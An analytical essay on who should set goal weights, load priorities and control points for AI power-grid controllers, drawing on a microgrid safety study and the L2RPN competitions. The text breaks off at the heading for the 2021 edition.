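# Dividing Responsibility Between AI Practitioners and Domain Experts in the Design of Power Grid Controllers

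## Grid controllers, the people who design them, and the three decisions at issue

A power grid controller is a device or program that monitors an electricity network and takes or recommends actions to keep it within limits. Some controllers are simple relays that open a switch when the current through a line gets too high. Others, most of them still research projects, are neural networks trained in simulation to reroute power around an overloaded line. In both cases, people decide beforehand what the controller should achieve, how much weight each goal gets, and which equipment the controller may act on.

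For a trained controller, these choices involve two groups. AI practitioners select the data, write the training objective, and train and test the controller. Domain experts, such as power engineers and experienced operators, know the grid from designing or running it. An algorithm can search for the best action once somebody has defined "best", and the two groups bring different knowledge to that definition. It is an open question which group should have the final say, or whether somebody else should.

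### What keeps a grid secure

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the towns and factories that use it. Generation has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. If demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current falls. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

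Besides balance, a secure grid needs line currents and voltages that stay within limits. Current heats a line, so each line has a thermal limit, the most current it can carry without exceeding its temperature rating. Researchers divide a line's current by this limit to get its loading ratio, and a ratio close to one means the line is near its limit. An overload that persists may disconnect the line, as *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes. The power then shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them too. Voltage must also stay within a set range, because low voltage may cause part of the grid to collapse and high voltage may damage equipment or cause it to disconnect.

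Operators also have to prepare for equipment failures. Under the (N-1) criterion, which the European Union defines in its rules on running transmission systems, a grid must be able to lose any one element without the rest breaking a limit. Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 60 each. If one fails, the other has to carry 120, so unless the operator has a remedy ready, the two lines together may carry only 100 megawatts, 20 less than they do now.

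The same rules classify a grid's condition. Each system operator, the organisation that runs a transmission grid and is responsible for its security, has a list of possible failures that it must simulate at least once every 15 minutes. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would stay within them after any listed failure, provided the operator used the remedies available. In the alert state, the grid is still within its limits, but at least one listed failure would breach them even if the operator used those remedies. In the emergency state, the grid already breaches at least one limit.

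The limits depend partly on physics and partly on judgement. Before anyone designs a controller, each system operator has to specify them for every element of its grid, including how far above its normal rating a line may run and for how long.

When the grid is close to exceeding a limit, operators can change its topology, switching the connections inside substations so that power takes other routes. They can also redispatch, paying some power stations to produce more and others less. As a last resort, they can shed load, disconnecting some customers to prevent a wider collapse. Much of the AI research concerns topology. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) explains that switching is cheaper than redispatch but difficult because of the vast number of possible combinations.

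### Programmed and trained controllers

An engineer who programs a controller writes down what it should do. The rule might be to open breaker 7 if the current through line 12 stays above its limit for ten minutes. Another engineer can read the rule, disagree with it and change ten minutes to five.

A trained controller learns how to act instead of following a rule that people can read. Most of the research uses reinforcement learning, which *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, defines as learning by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The program being trained, called the agent, practises in a simulator that contains the physics of power flow and the grid's operating constraints (*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, 2026). At each step, the agent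 receives the state of the simulated grid and picks an action. The simulator then calculates the new state and a number called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which maps states to actions, so that the agent collects more reward over time. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way on a five-node grid, in simulated weeks of 2,016 five-minute steps.

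People's intentions enter a trained controller chiefly through the reward function, the formula that scores its performance during training, so small details of that formula matter. The reward function that Lautenbacher and colleagues call conventional squares each line's margin (its limit minus its current, or zero if the line is overloaded) and adds up the squares. If two lines have limits of 100 amps and both carry 90, the score is 10² + 10² = 200. If one carries 110 amps and the other 70, the total current is the same but the score is 0 + 30² = 900, so for that moment the formula ranks an overload well above a safe state.

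Over time, though, a lasting overload can lead to the loss of a line and of reward, so the agent may learn to avoid it anyway, and Lautenbacher and colleagues add expert rules as protection. Still, a power engineer would probably notice the oddity quickly, while someone who knows only the learning algorithm could easily miss it.

Practitioners also know things that engineers miss. *Learning to Run Power Networks* found that a simple reward for keeping the grid running guided the search for good actions better than complex formulas with several goals. An engineer who insists on eight goals in the reward may therefore get a worse controller. But a reward based only on keeping the grid running leaves out cost, which must then be handled some other way or ignored. The paper's recipe also adds heuristics from grid practice, on the grounds that reinforcement learning alone was not sufficient.

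Preferences are also harder to change in a trained controller. An engineer can edit a number in a programmed controller, but in a trained one that number has already shaped thousands of neural network parameters, so changing it generally means retraining. Lautenbacher and colleagues ran a separate training for every set of weights they tried.

None of this is routine in control rooms yet. In August 2025, ERCOT listed two current uses of machine learning, a forecasting tool and a detector of anomalous market prices. Neither operates the grid. According to the white paper, power system experts may hesitate to trust a recommendation when they cannot see how the model produced it.

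### The people involved

Practitioners and domain experts work alongside several other parties, including control-room operators, who take or approve actions on the grid in real time. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes operators as highly trained engineers who rely on experience, mostly explore remedies by hand and check them in a simulation tool. They have limited time to act. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Switching is quick, while starting a power station can take hours. An operator with only minutes to decide cannot also reconsider how much weight to give an outage.

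Control room staff work for an organisation called the system operator, such as RTE in France, TenneT in the Netherlands or PJM in the eastern United States. A vendor may build and sell the controller, and may know things about its training that the buyer does not. Regulators approve many of the system operator's methods, decide which of its costs customers will pay, and can require it to give reasons.

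One person can hold more than one of these roles. Staff of two system operators, 50Hertz and TenneT, co-wrote the five-node study, and Marot and colleagues work in RTE's research and AI laboratory. Different roles also require different knowledge. Mussi and colleagues argue that operators on shift may not need to understand the underlying algorithms, provided that the AI's actions ensure safety, whereas policy-makers and technical staff may need to know how a given configuration affects the whole system. If operators take the algorithm on trust, someone else has to establish that its actions are safe.

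### Trade-offs, goal weights and control points

A trade-off is a choice in which gaining on one goal means losing on another, and the designers of a controller have to specify those goals. For a congested grid, Mussi and colleagues list overloads, the use of renewable energy, and the operators' workload. Lautenbacher and colleagues use line loading, distance from the grid's default layout, and how often the switches move. A goal that nobody lists has no influence on the controller, even if the public cares about it.

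European Union law also sets criteria for choosing a remedy. Under its operating rules, a system operator must choose the most effective and economical remedy, act as close to real time as it can, consider the risk that the switching itself causes a fault, and prefer remedies that leave the most capacity for trade between price zones. The rules don't quantify these criteria, so the system operator has to balance them when they conflict.

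Goal weights are those numbers. The usual device is a weighted sum,

J = w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ...

in which each c measures how badly an action does on one goal and each w says how much that goal counts. The controller looks for the action with the lowest J. (Reinforcement learning usually turns the sign round and maximises a reward, which changes nothing of substance.) In the five-node study the weights are never negative and add up to one. But some weights go by other names. The study's reward for leaving the grid's layout alone has a small penalty for minor deviations and a larger one beyond a threshold. The threshold and both penalties are choices that the designers made, just as much as w1 and w2.

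Another decision is the control point, the place and level in the grid at which a controller may act, from a single device up to a central control room. Mussi and colleagues contrast distributed and hierarchical arrangements. In a distributed arrangement, several AI agents each receive data from part of the grid and act there, which keeps every decision simple enough for a person to follow. In a hierarchical arrangement, a high-level decision, such as cutting the load in one region by 20 per cent, comes first, and lower-level actions on generators and switches carry it out. The control point also limits which trade-offs a controller can make. A controller that can only operate the switches in one substation cannot use redispatch, and it may relieve a nearby line while putting more strain on a distant one for which it has no data.

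Some conditions should be kept out of the reward sum and treated as hard limits, which the controller may not break however much reward it would gain. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a controller that separates limits from goals in its software. Its policy learns from the reward alone. A separate program, the shield, simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed a loading ratio of one. Because the shield checks only line loading one step ahead, an action that causes trouble an hour later can still pass.

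### The price of an undelivered megawatt-hour

An invented example shows how much can hang on one weight. A line is near its limit and there are two possible actions. Action A costs 8,000 euros and leaves 2 megawatt-hours (MWh) of expected undelivered energy, meaning the energy that customers will go without on average, over all the ways the next hours might turn out. Action B costs 2,000 euros and leaves 6 MWh. Let money have a weight of 1, and charge V euros for each undelivered MWh. Then

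J(A) = 8,000 + 2V

J(B) = 2,000 + 6V

The two totals are equal when 4V = 6,000, so at V = 1,500. Below that value B has the lower total and is chosen, and above it A is. At V = 1,000, B totals 8,000 and A totals 10,000. At V = 3,000, A totals 14,000 and B totals 20,000. Whoever set V therefore determined the action, perhaps years earlier and without ever having heard of this line.

A hard limit of 5 MWh would rule out B whatever V is. A limit of 1 MWh would rule out both, and the controller would then need an instruction for when nothing is allowed. Market software often avoids this problem by setting a very high penalty price for breaking a limit. Order No. 844 of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission requires market operators to publish such prices.

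People also supply the other inputs, including the forecast. At V = 2,000, A has the lower total, 12,000 against B's 14,000. If a better forecast cut B's expected loss from 6 MWh to 4.5, B's total would fall to 11,000 and B would be chosen instead. The forecast can be right or wrong, and a power engineer or a statistician can check a series of such forecasts against what happened. V, by contrast, is the monetary value placed on an outage, and expertise in the grid or in machine learning gives no one special authority to set it.

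Admittedly, the value that consumers place on an uninterrupted supply can be measured. Where a country needs this figure to set a reliability standard, the EU's regulation on the electricity market (European Union, 2024) requires the regulator or another designated authority to determine a single "value of lost load", publish it, and update it at least every five years. *Variation in the VOLL in Member States*, from ACER, the EU agency in which the national energy regulators cooperate, shows values from 7,000 euros per MWh in Greece to 69,000 in the Netherlands.

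All of these are far above 1,500, so A would be the better choice everywhere. If A's cost rose to 62,000 euros, the threshold would rise to 15,000. With the same lines and physics, A would then be the better choice in seven of the thirteen territories in ACER's data, including France and Italy, and B would be better in the other six, including Belgium and Sweden.

Real differences between countries may explain some of that spread, but not all of it. ACER's *Security EU Electricity supply 2024* (2024) reports that the method for assessing what consumers would lose can alone change the estimate fivefold. ACER's *Public consultation on economic input data for European electricity system modelling* (2026) attributes part of the variation in national figures to inconsistent use of a common methodology. Although a public authority's V has a known author and follows a legal procedure, it is therefore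 not very precise.

Authorities set the value of lost load to decide how reliable a country's supply should be, and the regulation's article on it does not require the designer of a real-time controller to use that figure. A practitioner who needs a V for a reward function can use the official figure, ask the system operator for one, or make one up.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean making a decision, carrying it out, answering for it, or being legally liable for it, and in the example these can fall to four different parties. The engineer who set V at 3,000 made the decision. The control-room operator who approved action A that night carried it out. The system operator has to answer if the regulator asks why it spent 8,000 euros. If a factory sues over its share of the 2 MWh, who pays depends on liability law, and it might be the system operator, the vendor or nobody.

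The European Union's operating rules already separate some of these. System operators must design, prepare and activate the remedies. Large grid users and local network companies must carry out the instructions they receive. A system operator that uses a remedy outside the standard categories must justify it to the regulator at least once a year, and the justification becomes public.

In 2020, Marot and colleagues argued that responsibility and accountability in running a grid "can only be reasonably achieved by humans today", and that responsibility for managing the system ultimately falls on its operators. This is plausible as a view of who should approve an action in real time, but it leaves out the person who made the earlier decision, since an operator may be approving an option that ranked first because of weights someone else chose. Marot and colleagues do ask that an assistant make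 it clear who is in charge. Real-time grid practice offers a model for this, described by Mussi and colleagues, in which operating rules designate a lead operator in advance when several parties have to coordinate, but this arrangement doesn't identify who chose the weights.

### Who might decide

AI practitioners could make the three decisions, since they write the formula and know what a learning algorithm will do with it. Domain experts have the better claim if knowing how a grid fails matters most. A study of microgrids, which are small local grids, argues that practitioners and experts should decide jointly. The operator on shift could also decide, since they see the situation and have to act on it. Or a public authority could set at least the values that affect the public, as European regulators already do for the value of lost load.

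## The microgrid study: practitioners and experts decide together

In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) ask what can go wrong when AI takes over decisions that people used to make in a microgrid. They argue that AI practitioners and domain experts should decide together on the controller's design and every later redesign.

A microgrid is a group of electricity users and small generators that can run connected to the main grid or on its own, as an "island". It is small and lacks the main grid's buffers, so a passing cloud or a few dozen ovens can upset its balance of supply and demand, and its controllers have little time to react.

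The paper covers structural vulnerability, its authors' term for weaknesses that a system has by design, before any storm or attack. It does not cover vulnerability to outside events.

### A desk study without a working grid

The team consisted of three sociologists and two computer scientists who work as AI consultants. In January 2021 they took the most cited review of AI in smart grids and chose three functions that a microgrid needs to keep running: forecasting, fault detection and energy management. They then searched Google Scholar for peer-reviewed articles on AI in these functions, published between 2015 and July 2022, and discussed what they found. These discussions also shaped the framework they were applying to the articles. The team points out that this is common in qualitative research, but it means the microgrid illustrates their framework and doesn't test it.

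The microgrid study did not examine a microgrid in operation, and its team had no power engineer, although the paper advises practitioners to rely on domain experts. There was little to observe, because research on AI in microgrids consisted largely of simulations and experiments. Recent work suggests that much of it still does. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) describes a learned controller whose evaluation is a "single-seed, in-sample proof of concept", meaning that the controller was trained once and tested on its training data.

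### Three theories and five descriptors

Gazos and colleagues take their framework from three theories of safety. In normal accident theory, Charles Perrow argues that a system is prone to accidents when it is both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts interact in sequences that nobody expects or can readily see, and tightly coupled when one step follows another so fast that people have little chance to intervene. Power grids are a prime example of tight coupling for Perrow. He also sees a dilemma in systems with both features, because complex systems need local control to handle surprises, while tightly coupled ones need central control.

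High reliability theory comes from studies of organisations that cope well with such systems. These organisations let local staff spot and respond to hazards, while a central body keeps an overview and coordinates. They also depend on well-trained people who can improvise.

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the system it controls, called a "process model", and accidents become more likely when this model no longer matches the system. An operator's process model is a mental model, while a neural network learns its process model from training data.

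From these theories the authors derive five descriptors of a system:

- **System behaviour** runs from linear to complex. It is more complex when parts serve several functions at once and many feedback loops connect them.
- **Mode of control** runs from tight to loose, depending on how much time and choice there is between one step and the next.
- **Points of control** run from centralised to decentralised.
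- **System dynamics** run from low to high. They include operational changes, such as the hourly swings in demand, and structural ones, such as new equipment, new rules or new goals.
- **Adaptive capacity** runs from low to high, and reflects how well the controllers cope with events outside their routine.

The descriptors have no units or thresholds, so two teams could rate the same microgrid differently. Under the scheme, a change in the controller's goals or their weights counts as a structural change, just as a new solar array does. Gazos and colleagues want practitioners and experts to deliberate before retraining the controller for either.

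### Forecasting

A microgrid needs a forecast of demand over the coming hours and days. If a controller has a forecast of a peak at six o'clock, it can charge a battery at four instead of having to react within moments. A good forecast therefore loosens the coupling by giving the controller more time to act. But fault detection and energy management may use the same forecast, so an error in it can affect both.

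Practitioners train the forecasting model, but Gazos and colleagues argue that practitioners can hardly judge on their own whether the data contain all the relevant variables. Domain experts have to supply the criteria for that judgment. An engineer might know, for instance, that a local factory closes for two weeks every August, which weather data would not show.

They also claim that neural networks cannot yet reliably estimate their own uncertainty. Operators need such estimates to decide how much generation to hold in reserve, and designers could use a rise in uncertainty as a sign that a model is due for retraining. They cite a 2023 article on machine learning in healthcare, so the claim is worth checking against newer work on energy.

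The usual test is calibration, which checks, for example, whether a range that should contain the true demand 90 per cent of the time actually does. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, ran this kind of test on data from the Texas grid. Older kinds of neural network were overconfident. Chronos-Bolt, a model pretrained on large collections of data from many fields, was much better calibrated. On a score that combines calibration with precision, where lower is better, it scored 1.72 per cent for demand, compared with 2.11 and 2.86 for the two older networks. So "cannot" is too strong, at least in ordinary conditions.

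However, a forecast can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong at particular times of day. Suppose a model forecasts a level that demand should stay below 90 per cent of the time. Demand stays below it 98 per cent of the time at midday, but only 82 per cent in the evening. The average is 90, so the pooled error is zero, although the forecast is off by eight points at both times. An engineer would worry about the evening, when demand exceeds the level nearly twice as often as it should. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports systematic errors in pretrained models that pooled measures of this kind understate. A standard correction after training improved calibration in only 62 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset.

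Uncertainty is harder still to estimate in unfamiliar conditions. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared twelve methods on seven engineering datasets, none of them about electricity demand, in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. One popular method, the deep ensemble, trains several networks and combines their outputs. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the true value 96 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 60 per cent of the time under the most severe shifts. The ranges still tended to be wider where the errors were larger, so an engineer could treat a widening range as a reason to check the model, but shouldn't use it to size the reserve.

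Debnath and Mia (2026) report more hopeful results in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*. They say their model's 90 per cent ranges contained the actual load 89.6 per cent of the time in heatwaves and 90.1 per cent of the time in cold snaps. But the paper is a preprint, and one passage of its literature review is unintelligible, so I would want someone else to reproduce the figures before I relied on them.

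*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a different remedy, which shifts the forecast range every hour based on the model's errors over the past 14 days. That should help with gradual change, but errors from two mild weeks provide little information about the first night of a record frost.

The claim about uncertainty therefore holds only in a weaker form. The estimates can be good in ordinary conditions but are least dependable in new ones. Someone has to judge which conditions are new for a particular grid, which takes an engineer's knowledge more than a programmer's.

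### Fault detection

Fault detection has three steps: noticing that something has gone wrong, identifying what and where, and isolating the damaged part before the problem spreads. Conventional methods compare measurements with preset limits. A trained model can also sort faults into types, and it may catch anomalies that those limits miss.

However, the model can only deal with faults like those in its training data. Practitioners and experts have to collect or simulate enough examples, and a simulation may differ from the real grid. The natural split is for experts to say which faults are possible and whether the simulated ones look right, while practitioners work out how much data the model needs and test the result.

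Gazos and colleagues add that every change to the microgrid's layout requires retraining, which can introduce new errors. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on new data loses what it learned before. Newer work softens this claim too. Karabulut, Manna and Develder (2025), in *Generalization of Graph Neural Network Models for Distribution Grid Fault Detection*, tested models on different layouts of a 123-node grid. The best one lost about 12 per cent of its F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. A new layout thus need not make a model useless, but the F1 score doesn't show which faults the model now misses, and whether the loss is acceptable depends on that.

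Speed is the other difficulty, because more complex models take longer to run and a microgrid with little inertia needs a fast response. The study suggests pairing a central AI model, which can recognise many kinds of fault, with simpler local devices that react faster. However, these devices add interactions that make the design more complex.

### Energy management: weights, priorities and control points

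The energy management system coordinates generators, batteries and demand, and it involves most of the value judgements. Its goals include fewer outages, stable use of renewable energy, and economic and ecological aims. Gazos and colleagues observe that the relative weights of these goals can change over time. They want practitioners and experts to make any such change explicit, because the weights are used in retraining.

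For example, suppose a team first trains a controller with a weight of 0.7 on avoiding outages and 0.3 on cost. A year later, after fuel prices rise, a practitioner retrains it with 0.5 on each. No one can read the weights off the retrained network, so an engineer without a written record may learn of the change only when outages become more frequent.

Cost is also harder to separate from critical functions than the paper's scheme implies. The paper restricts its analysis to critical functions and gives the optimisation of production costs as an example of a non-critical one. Yet it includes economic aims among the goals of energy management, which it classes as critical. A system that weighs cost against outages in one formula cannot treat cost as a separate, non-critical function.

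Energy management also involves ranking users. Designers may class some loads as critical, which the system must supply at all times, and others as controllable, which it may cut back in a disruption. The microgrid study describes this as a social choice as well as a technical one, since it puts some people ahead of others. It warns that an AI system will take its categories from historical data and so may repeat old priorities after needs have changed. For example, operators may have kept a cold store running through every past shortage. If a small workshop has since replaced the store and a dialysis patient has moved in next door, a model trained on the old records could still put the workshop ahead of the patient.

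Misjudged priorities do harm even without AI, as in Texas in February 2021, when utilities cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations. The word "will" is probably too strong, because a designer can write the list of critical loads by hand and make it a hard limit. Any bias then comes from the author of the list. The warning applies best to models that learn priorities from past decisions.

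Practitioners and experts also have to decide where the controller should act. A microgrid has three levels of control. Primary controllers respond in less than a second using only local measurements. A secondary controller manages the microgrid as a whole, on time scales of up to an hour. The tertiary level adjusts the microgrid to the needs of the main grid over longer periods.

Central control gives an overview of the microgrid and allows coordinated responses. It suits small installations, those that rarely change, and those where privacy or security comes first. But if the central controller fails, the whole system may fail. Local controllers react faster, keep working when the centre is down, and make it easier to add equipment, but they need a reliable communication network to coordinate. Some researchers propose combining the two, with a supervising agent that observes the whole microgrid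 without interfering with the local controllers.

Gazos and colleagues offer no formula for the balance, and they doubt that any one balance will stay right, so designers have to keep monitoring it. Designers also have to plan every handover in advance because an AI controller, unlike a human team, can't improvise and can pass control up or down only along paths that someone has built.

### Retraining and layered AI modules

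Gazos and colleagues distinguish adaptive operation, which AI can do by itself, from adaptive restructuring, which it cannot. Adaptive operation responds to events within the scope of the design, such as a hot afternoon similar to those in the training data. Adaptive restructuring responds to events beyond that scope, such as a new emissions rule, and requires people to retrain the controller or redesign the system. A neural network often gives no sign that events have moved beyond the scope of the design.

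The microgrid study suggests that designers widen the scope beforehand by training a forecasting model on data from similar regions with more extreme weather, then fine-tuning it on the local microgrid. The Texas results support the general idea. Za'ter and Hodge found that pretrained models' demand forecasts were off by 7.8 to 12.3 per cent on average before fine-tuning, and by about 3 per cent after fine-tuning on Texas data. In zones left out of the training, the best pretrained model's error rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 per cent, while an older network's error rose from 3.8 to 6.2 per cent.

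If the model is pretrained, however, the local practitioners and experts decide together only about the fine-tuning. The model's developers chose most of its training data, from fields such as finance, weather and retail, and may never have spoken to anyone who runs the microgrid.

A digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular microgrid, can make retraining faster, but a controller that succeeds in simulation may not succeed outside it. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports on a trained controller that ran an industrial site's energy system for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour over 90 simulated days, against 8.8 for a rule-based controller. In three days of real operation, the trained controller cost 8.6 cents, against 8.3 for the rule-based one, and also did worse on security of supply. Three days is a short trial,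 but a team that had retrained on the simulation alone would have expected the trained controller to clearly outperform the rule-based one.

Gazos and colleagues worry most about several AI modules working together. Researchers tend to propose AI for forecasting, fault detection or energy management, but Gazos and colleagues found no discussion of what happens when all three use it at once. Since energy management relies on the other two, one failing module could set off a cascade. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) gives some evidence of how such a cascade could begin. The demand forecaster Chronos-2 did best when its inputs included accurate forecasts of other quantities, and got worse as those forecasts became noisier. Another model, TimesNet, handled severe noise better. This decline in accuracy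 is far from a cascade, but it means that a team can't pick the best forecaster without knowing how good its inputs will be.

The authors propose five countermeasures. The team should map and monitor the connections between modules, balance central against local control, and provide backups, such as a conventionally programmed controller that can take over. The team should also build in a "safe fail", which stops the AI in an orderly way so that human operators can examine the problem and intervene. At each retraining, it should reconsider the original goals and how they have changed.

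They also offer a four-step template for anyone thinking of adding AI to an existing system:

1. Identify the controllers that might use AI and map how they interact with equipment and people.
2. Check whether AI could plausibly improve at least one of the five descriptors. If not, state the real reason for wanting it, such as lower costs.
3. Rate the system on all five descriptors.
4. Work out which descriptors the team can influence to avoid new vulnerabilities.

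The second step is the most useful for accountability because it gives the team a chance to say no and makes it harder to present a cost saving as a safety measure. But no step requires the team to ask who approved the goal weights, or even what they are.

### The argument for joint decision

Gazos and colleagues don't set out their argument formally. Reconstructed from the paper, it goes roughly like this:

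1. People fix a controller's goals, load priorities and control points when they design it.
2. Once an autonomous controller is running, no one corrects its individual actions, so safety depends heavily on the design.
3. Equipment and goals change, so people have to revisit the design again and again.
4. Practitioners can't judge alone which data and goals matter for a grid, and domain experts can't judge alone what training will make of them.
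5. Therefore practitioners and domain experts should make the design choices together, at the start and at every retraining.

Most of this is sound, but the premise that no one corrects the controller holds only if the designers decide to leave people out. A controller that only recommends actions to an operator would need a different argument. Where models cope with new layouts, as in the fault-detection tests, there is also less need for revisiting than the paper suggests, though the need remains when goals change.

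The argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge to authority. Both groups know something essential, which is a reason to consult both, but it doesn't follow that they should decide, or that nobody else should. This gap matters little for forecasts but, as with the price of an undelivered megawatt-hour, it matters a great deal for choosing who loses power first, which the authors themselves call a social choice.

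They also don't show that joint teams build safer controllers. A desk study of other people's proposals couldn't show that, because it would require comparing projects organised in different ways.

### Who settles it, who operates and who is missing

Suppose the engineer wants a weight of 0.8 on avoiding outages. The practitioner finds that at 0.8 the controller learns to keep the battery full and never use it, which doubles the running cost, and proposes 0.6 instead. Both are right about the facts. The paper contains no rule for resolving this disagreement and names nobody to sign off on the result. In practice, the controller is trained with the weight in the training script, so without a rule the decision may fall to whoever starts the training run.

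Even if Gazos and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities and left the allocation of authority to others, the advice to "make the shift explicit" is incomplete without specifying who should be told. A company could fill this gap with little extra work by recording the weights before each retraining, naming the person who approved them, and asking someone outside the team to review them, as North American grid rules already require for some automatic protection schemes.

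The operators' role is a more serious problem. In the study's model, former operators help select data and guide training but no longer help run the system. This matters little at the primary level, where nobody can act within a second. At the tertiary level people have an hour or more, which is often enough to check a plan, so the case for removing them is weakest there. Yet *Reliability as a Design Principle* (2026), a review of renewable microgrids, reports that most existing AI applications target tertiary-level decisions.

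It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. High reliability theorists answered Perrow by pointing to well-trained human operators, as the paper notes, and its safe-fail mechanism depends on human operators stepping in when the AI stops. Someone who hasn't run the microgrid in five years will be out of practice, and a successor may never have run it. The same loss would affect retraining, because much of a former operator's value as a consultant comes from having run the grid. Regular drills might slow the decline, but they are not among the five countermeasures.

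Consumers have no part in the decision. They enter the model only as demand to forecast and as owners of solar panels and batteries that connect and disconnect. Gazos and colleagues concede that they have not considered consumers and other stakeholders, and they point to research on interactive machine learning, in which users help to shape a model, as a possible way to include them. Regulators give the public an indirect voice by limiting the design through laws, standards and certificates. But a national standard is unlikely to settle whether a workshop or a block of flats on a particular estate should lose power first. A microgrid may have few enough users to ask them directly.

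## The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions: the grid company writes the score, the entrants write the reward

Gazos and colleagues want practitioners and domain experts to make the design choices together. The organisers of the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions divide the choices instead. A team led by staff of the French system operator RTE decides what counts as running a grid well and turns that into a score. Entrants then build agents and train them however they like.

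The score is used to grade a finished agent on situations it has not seen before, while the reward function guides the agent at each step of training. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains that in the 2020 edition the organisers ranked every agent by the same score, but entrants were "free to design their own reward function". The competitions run in simulation, so they are better evidence of how people can divide the work than of how the controllers would perform on a real grid.

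### Rules of the simulated grid

RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps, and in 2020 each scenario lasted a week. The organisers tested agents on 24 of these scenarios, two for each month. They chose them to represent the problems operators face and kept them hidden from the entrants.

They also set what an agent could do. According to CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), the official page for one of that year's two tracks, an agent could connect or disconnect lines, regroup the equipment inside a substation, and redispatch power stations. It could alter at most one substation and one line per step, and then could not alter that equipment again for three steps. The simulator disconnected a line after a few steps of overload, or at once if the line exceeded twice its limit. The scenario ended if any customer lost supply.

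One track added an "opponent", a program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times. An agent that had done well in an earlier edition without an opponent did far worse when it faced one, according to *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020). The organisers' choice of scenarios therefore influenced which kind of agent would win, separately from the scoring formula.

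### The price of a blackout

The 2020 score began as a sum of money. At each step, with p as the market price of a megawatt-hour (MWh), the organisers calculated three costs:

losses = E_loss × p

redispatch = 2 × E_redispatch × p

blackout = Load × p × β, where β is greater than 1

Losses are the energy that the wires turn into heat, and the system operator has to buy energy to replace it. Redispatch counts double because the operator pays one producer to generate more and another to generate less. Switching costs nothing. The first two costs accumulate while the grid is running. After a failure, the third applies to every remaining step of the scenario.

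The price p appears in all three terms, so it cancels out when comparing two actions in the same hour. The remaining weights are 1, 2 and β, so one undelivered MWh counts as much as β/2 redispatched MWh. Suppose an agent could either redispatch 100 MWh, at a cost of 200p, or cut off a village that needs 10 MWh. If β is 10, cutting off the village costs 100p, so the agent does that. If β is 30, it costs 300p, so the agent redispatches instead.

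The organisers removed this choice by ending the scenario as soon as any customer loses supply. An agent that blacks out one village is therefore penalised for the demand of the entire grid until the end of the week. Entrants don't have to decide whom to disconnect, but the competitions can't show how an agent would handle that decision.

β times the market price is the V of the earlier example, the value placed on an undelivered MWh. At a price of 50 euros, β would have to be 140 to reach 7,000 euros, the lowest national figure in ACER's data. For the 2022 edition, Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, describe a blackout cost with no multiplier at all, which would put V at 50 euros.

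That value is far too low, but it made little difference to the ranking. If demand is 1,000 megawatts and a day remains, a blackout costs 24,000 × 50 = 1.2 million euros, whereas redispatching 100 megawatts all day costs 240,000. As Serré and colleagues point out, an agent that completes a scenario always scores better than one that fails. But if someone reused the formula and allowed agents to shed load, the low V would help determine who loses power.

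The organisers then rescaled the costs, which added another set of weights. In 2020 an immediate blackout earned −100 points, doing nothing earned 0, and completing the scenario earned 80. The last 20 points were for cutting operating costs further, but no agent won any of them, so in practice a score built from costs mostly measured survival. Marot and colleagues later wondered how hard it was to cut costs further and how large an incentive entrants would need to attempt it.

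### What the entrants decided

The first competition, in 2019, used a grid with 20 lines. The 2020 competition used larger grids and attracted over 300 participants. A team with no expertise in power systems, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, won both tracks, scoring 59.26 points for robustness against the opponent and 51.06 for adaptability to different shares of renewable energy.

Its reward function was simply the length of time the agent kept the grid running. Others used somewhat more elaborate formulas, most of which came with the simulator. This fits the finding in *Learning to Run Power Networks* about simple rewards. It also helps explain why nobody won the points for saving money, since an agent trained only to keep the grid running isn't rewarded for saving any.

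The entrants' other big decision was which actions to leave out. The 2020 grid allowed more than 70,000 switching actions, and every top-ten team cut these to 1,000 or fewer. Baidu's team used simple expert systems to choose its 1,000, while the Huawei team that came second for robustness started from 200.

Limiting the agent to a list of actions determines where in the grid it may act. It can't use an action that isn't on the list, even when nothing else would work. The teams kept the actions that did well in simulation, but an engineer might have wanted to remove some of them for reasons the simulator didn't include, such as an old switch that shouldn't be operated every day.

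Machine learning was not always decisive, either. The runner-up for adaptability, with 49.32 points, used none. It simulated 200 ranked actions and picked the best. Even the teams that used reinforcement learning had their agents simulate the most promising actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues took this to mean that the teams did not fully trust the learned decisions.

### The trust edition of 2021

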